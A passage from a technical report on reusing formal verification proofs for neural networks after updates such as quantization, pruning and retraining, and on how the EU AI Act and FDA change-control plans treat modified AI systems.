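| Hard queries 2.4 times as fast | 46.7 | 5.8 |
| Check that takes 5% of the full time and settles half of the hard queries | 60 | 7.5 |

Speeding up 90% of the queries saves about 20 minutes. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the GPUs can share the work evenly. If each hour-long query has to stay on one GPU, eight GPUs need 13 rounds for 100 of them, and the run takes 13 hours no matter how fast the easy queries are. The pipeline should also start the hard queries first, because the run takes 13.6 hours if it finishes all the easy ones first.

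The hard queries may take an hour only because they hit the time limit. In that case, a speedup of 2.4 would let those that needed up to 2.4 hours finish, while the others would still use the full hour. If none of the hard queries would finish within the hour, lowering the limit to 30 minutes would save 50 GPU-hours without losing any answers.

Reuse is more useful if the developer runs the easy queries more often than the hard ones. On eight GPUs, the 900 easy queries take 38 minutes, or 16 minutes with the speedup from reuse. That is short enough to check every candidate network during development and leave the 100 hard queries for versions intended for release. The speedup is uncertain because IVAN was measured on a verifier that does not use a GPU, and its gains came mostly from long queries.

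### Which updates suit reuse

Stored results are most useful when each neuron in the new network does roughly the same job as before.

| Update | Do neurons keep their roles? | What to reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | yes | search tree, templates |
| Light pruning | mostly | search tree, templates |
| Light fine-tuning | usually | layer ranges, search tree |
| Change to the last layer only | yes, in all earlier layers | stored ranges entering the last layer |
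| Retraining from scratch | no | query files, old counterexamples as test inputs |
| New architecture | no | query files, old counterexamples as test inputs |

After a network is retrained from scratch, a verifier can still load the old tree because the architecture is the same, but the old splits are little better than random ones. Training from a new random starting point changes both the order of the neurons in a layer and what they compute. The order is arbitrary, but changing it alone can change what a split means. In the small network, swapping the two hidden neurons leaves f unchanged, yet the split "first neuron active" now means x1 − x2 ≥ 0 instead of x1 + x2 ≥ 0.

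A developer who wants to reuse proofs can continue training from the released weights instead. There is less evidence that reuse works after fine-tuning than after compression, because IVAN's experiments did not include fine-tuning. The pipeline can at least measure how far an update has moved the values in each layer, as the FANC paper did, and skip proof reuse for a full verification run if the change is large.

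Old counterexamples are useful after any of these updates because they are inputs, which the pipeline can try on any network that accepts the same kind of input.

### Verifying the file that will run

Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and quantize it just before release. If they verify it before quantizing, the proof does not cover the network that users run. The pipeline should verify the quantized file and compare its hash with that of the installed file. A proof about the original network is still useful, because the second verification run can start from its search tree.

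Sometimes another program translates the ONNX file into instructions for a particular chip, and the hash of the ONNX file does not cover those instructions. Roy and colleagues describe a similar gap in current practice. VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so people merged several ONNX files for verification but deployed the separate originals. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query.

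A verifier can also compare two versions of a network directly. Suppose the property requires the small network's output to be at most 2.5, and the verifier has proved that it is at most 2. If the verifier can also prove that the new version's output is never more than 0.5 higher, the new version also satisfies the property. With the first output weight raised to 1.1, the difference is 0.1·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is at most 0.2, so the new output is at most 2.2.

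In VNN-LIB 2.0, a developer can declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues give retraining and quantization as examples of how such pairs arise. They expect a verifier to be much more efficient when it shares bounds between the two networks, but they do not measure the effect.

Comparing outputs that have different number types is harder because VNN-LIB 2.0 does not convert between types. A query can't subtract a 32-bit output from an 8-bit one, for example. The developer can declare all the values as real numbers, which lets the verifier ignore rounding. Many verifiers already do this implicitly. The declaration makes the assumption visible, but the proof may still not cover the arithmetic on the device.

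### The EU rules on modified systems

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or critical infrastructure. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how the Act treats updates. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment.

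Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Changes to the surrounding software can also be substantial modifications. Recital 128, which DATUREX reproduces, gives a new operating system as an example, so a record that covers only the weights could miss a relevant change.

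It is often unclear whether an update counts as a substantial modification. CERRE describes a company that regularly retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the system's performance may shift between demographic groups. Article 96 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission was still working on them in June 2026.

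In another of CERRE's hypothetical cases, two hospital systems use a risk score from a third. An update improves the third system, and its provider had planned the change in advance, so the update probably does not count as a substantial modification. But the scores shift, and the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their providers validated them. A proof has the same weakness, because it covers only the input region in the query. The pipeline should therefore check the input regions of all downstream networks when an upstream network changes.

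The Act does not require formal proof. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and Article 9 calls for tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider set beforehand. Verification records could still be useful in a new assessment. According to CERRE, the Commission's guide to EU product rules says manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. A proof that a property still holds after an update would be good evidence that the update did not affect that aspect of the system.

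These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk areas listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

### US rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned updates, but only for medical devices. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission when they change a device significantly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2022 law allows an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new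 submission.

FDA's current guidance for AI, the nonbinding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include the intended modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact.

Under the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, which the 2025 version replaced, manufacturers were to validate a modified device by comparing it with both the original and the most recent version, using separate test data, acceptance criteria fixed in advance and statistical tests. If a modification failed and they could not resolve the failure, they were to record it and not implement the modification. Comparing each update with the original guards against gradual decline over successive updates, as the fixed reference version does in the timeout policy.

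The guidance recommends statistical evidence but not formal proof. A manufacturer could presumably add a proof to its own acceptance criteria. It would then have to define how to treat a timeout, because a query that times out produces no proof, and without one the manufacturer would have to withhold the update.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published its own document on change control plans for software, which Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) summarises. The document assumes that planned changes will not alter the device's intended use. Taylor reported in October 2026, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the FDA aims to finalise, within twelve months, broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle.
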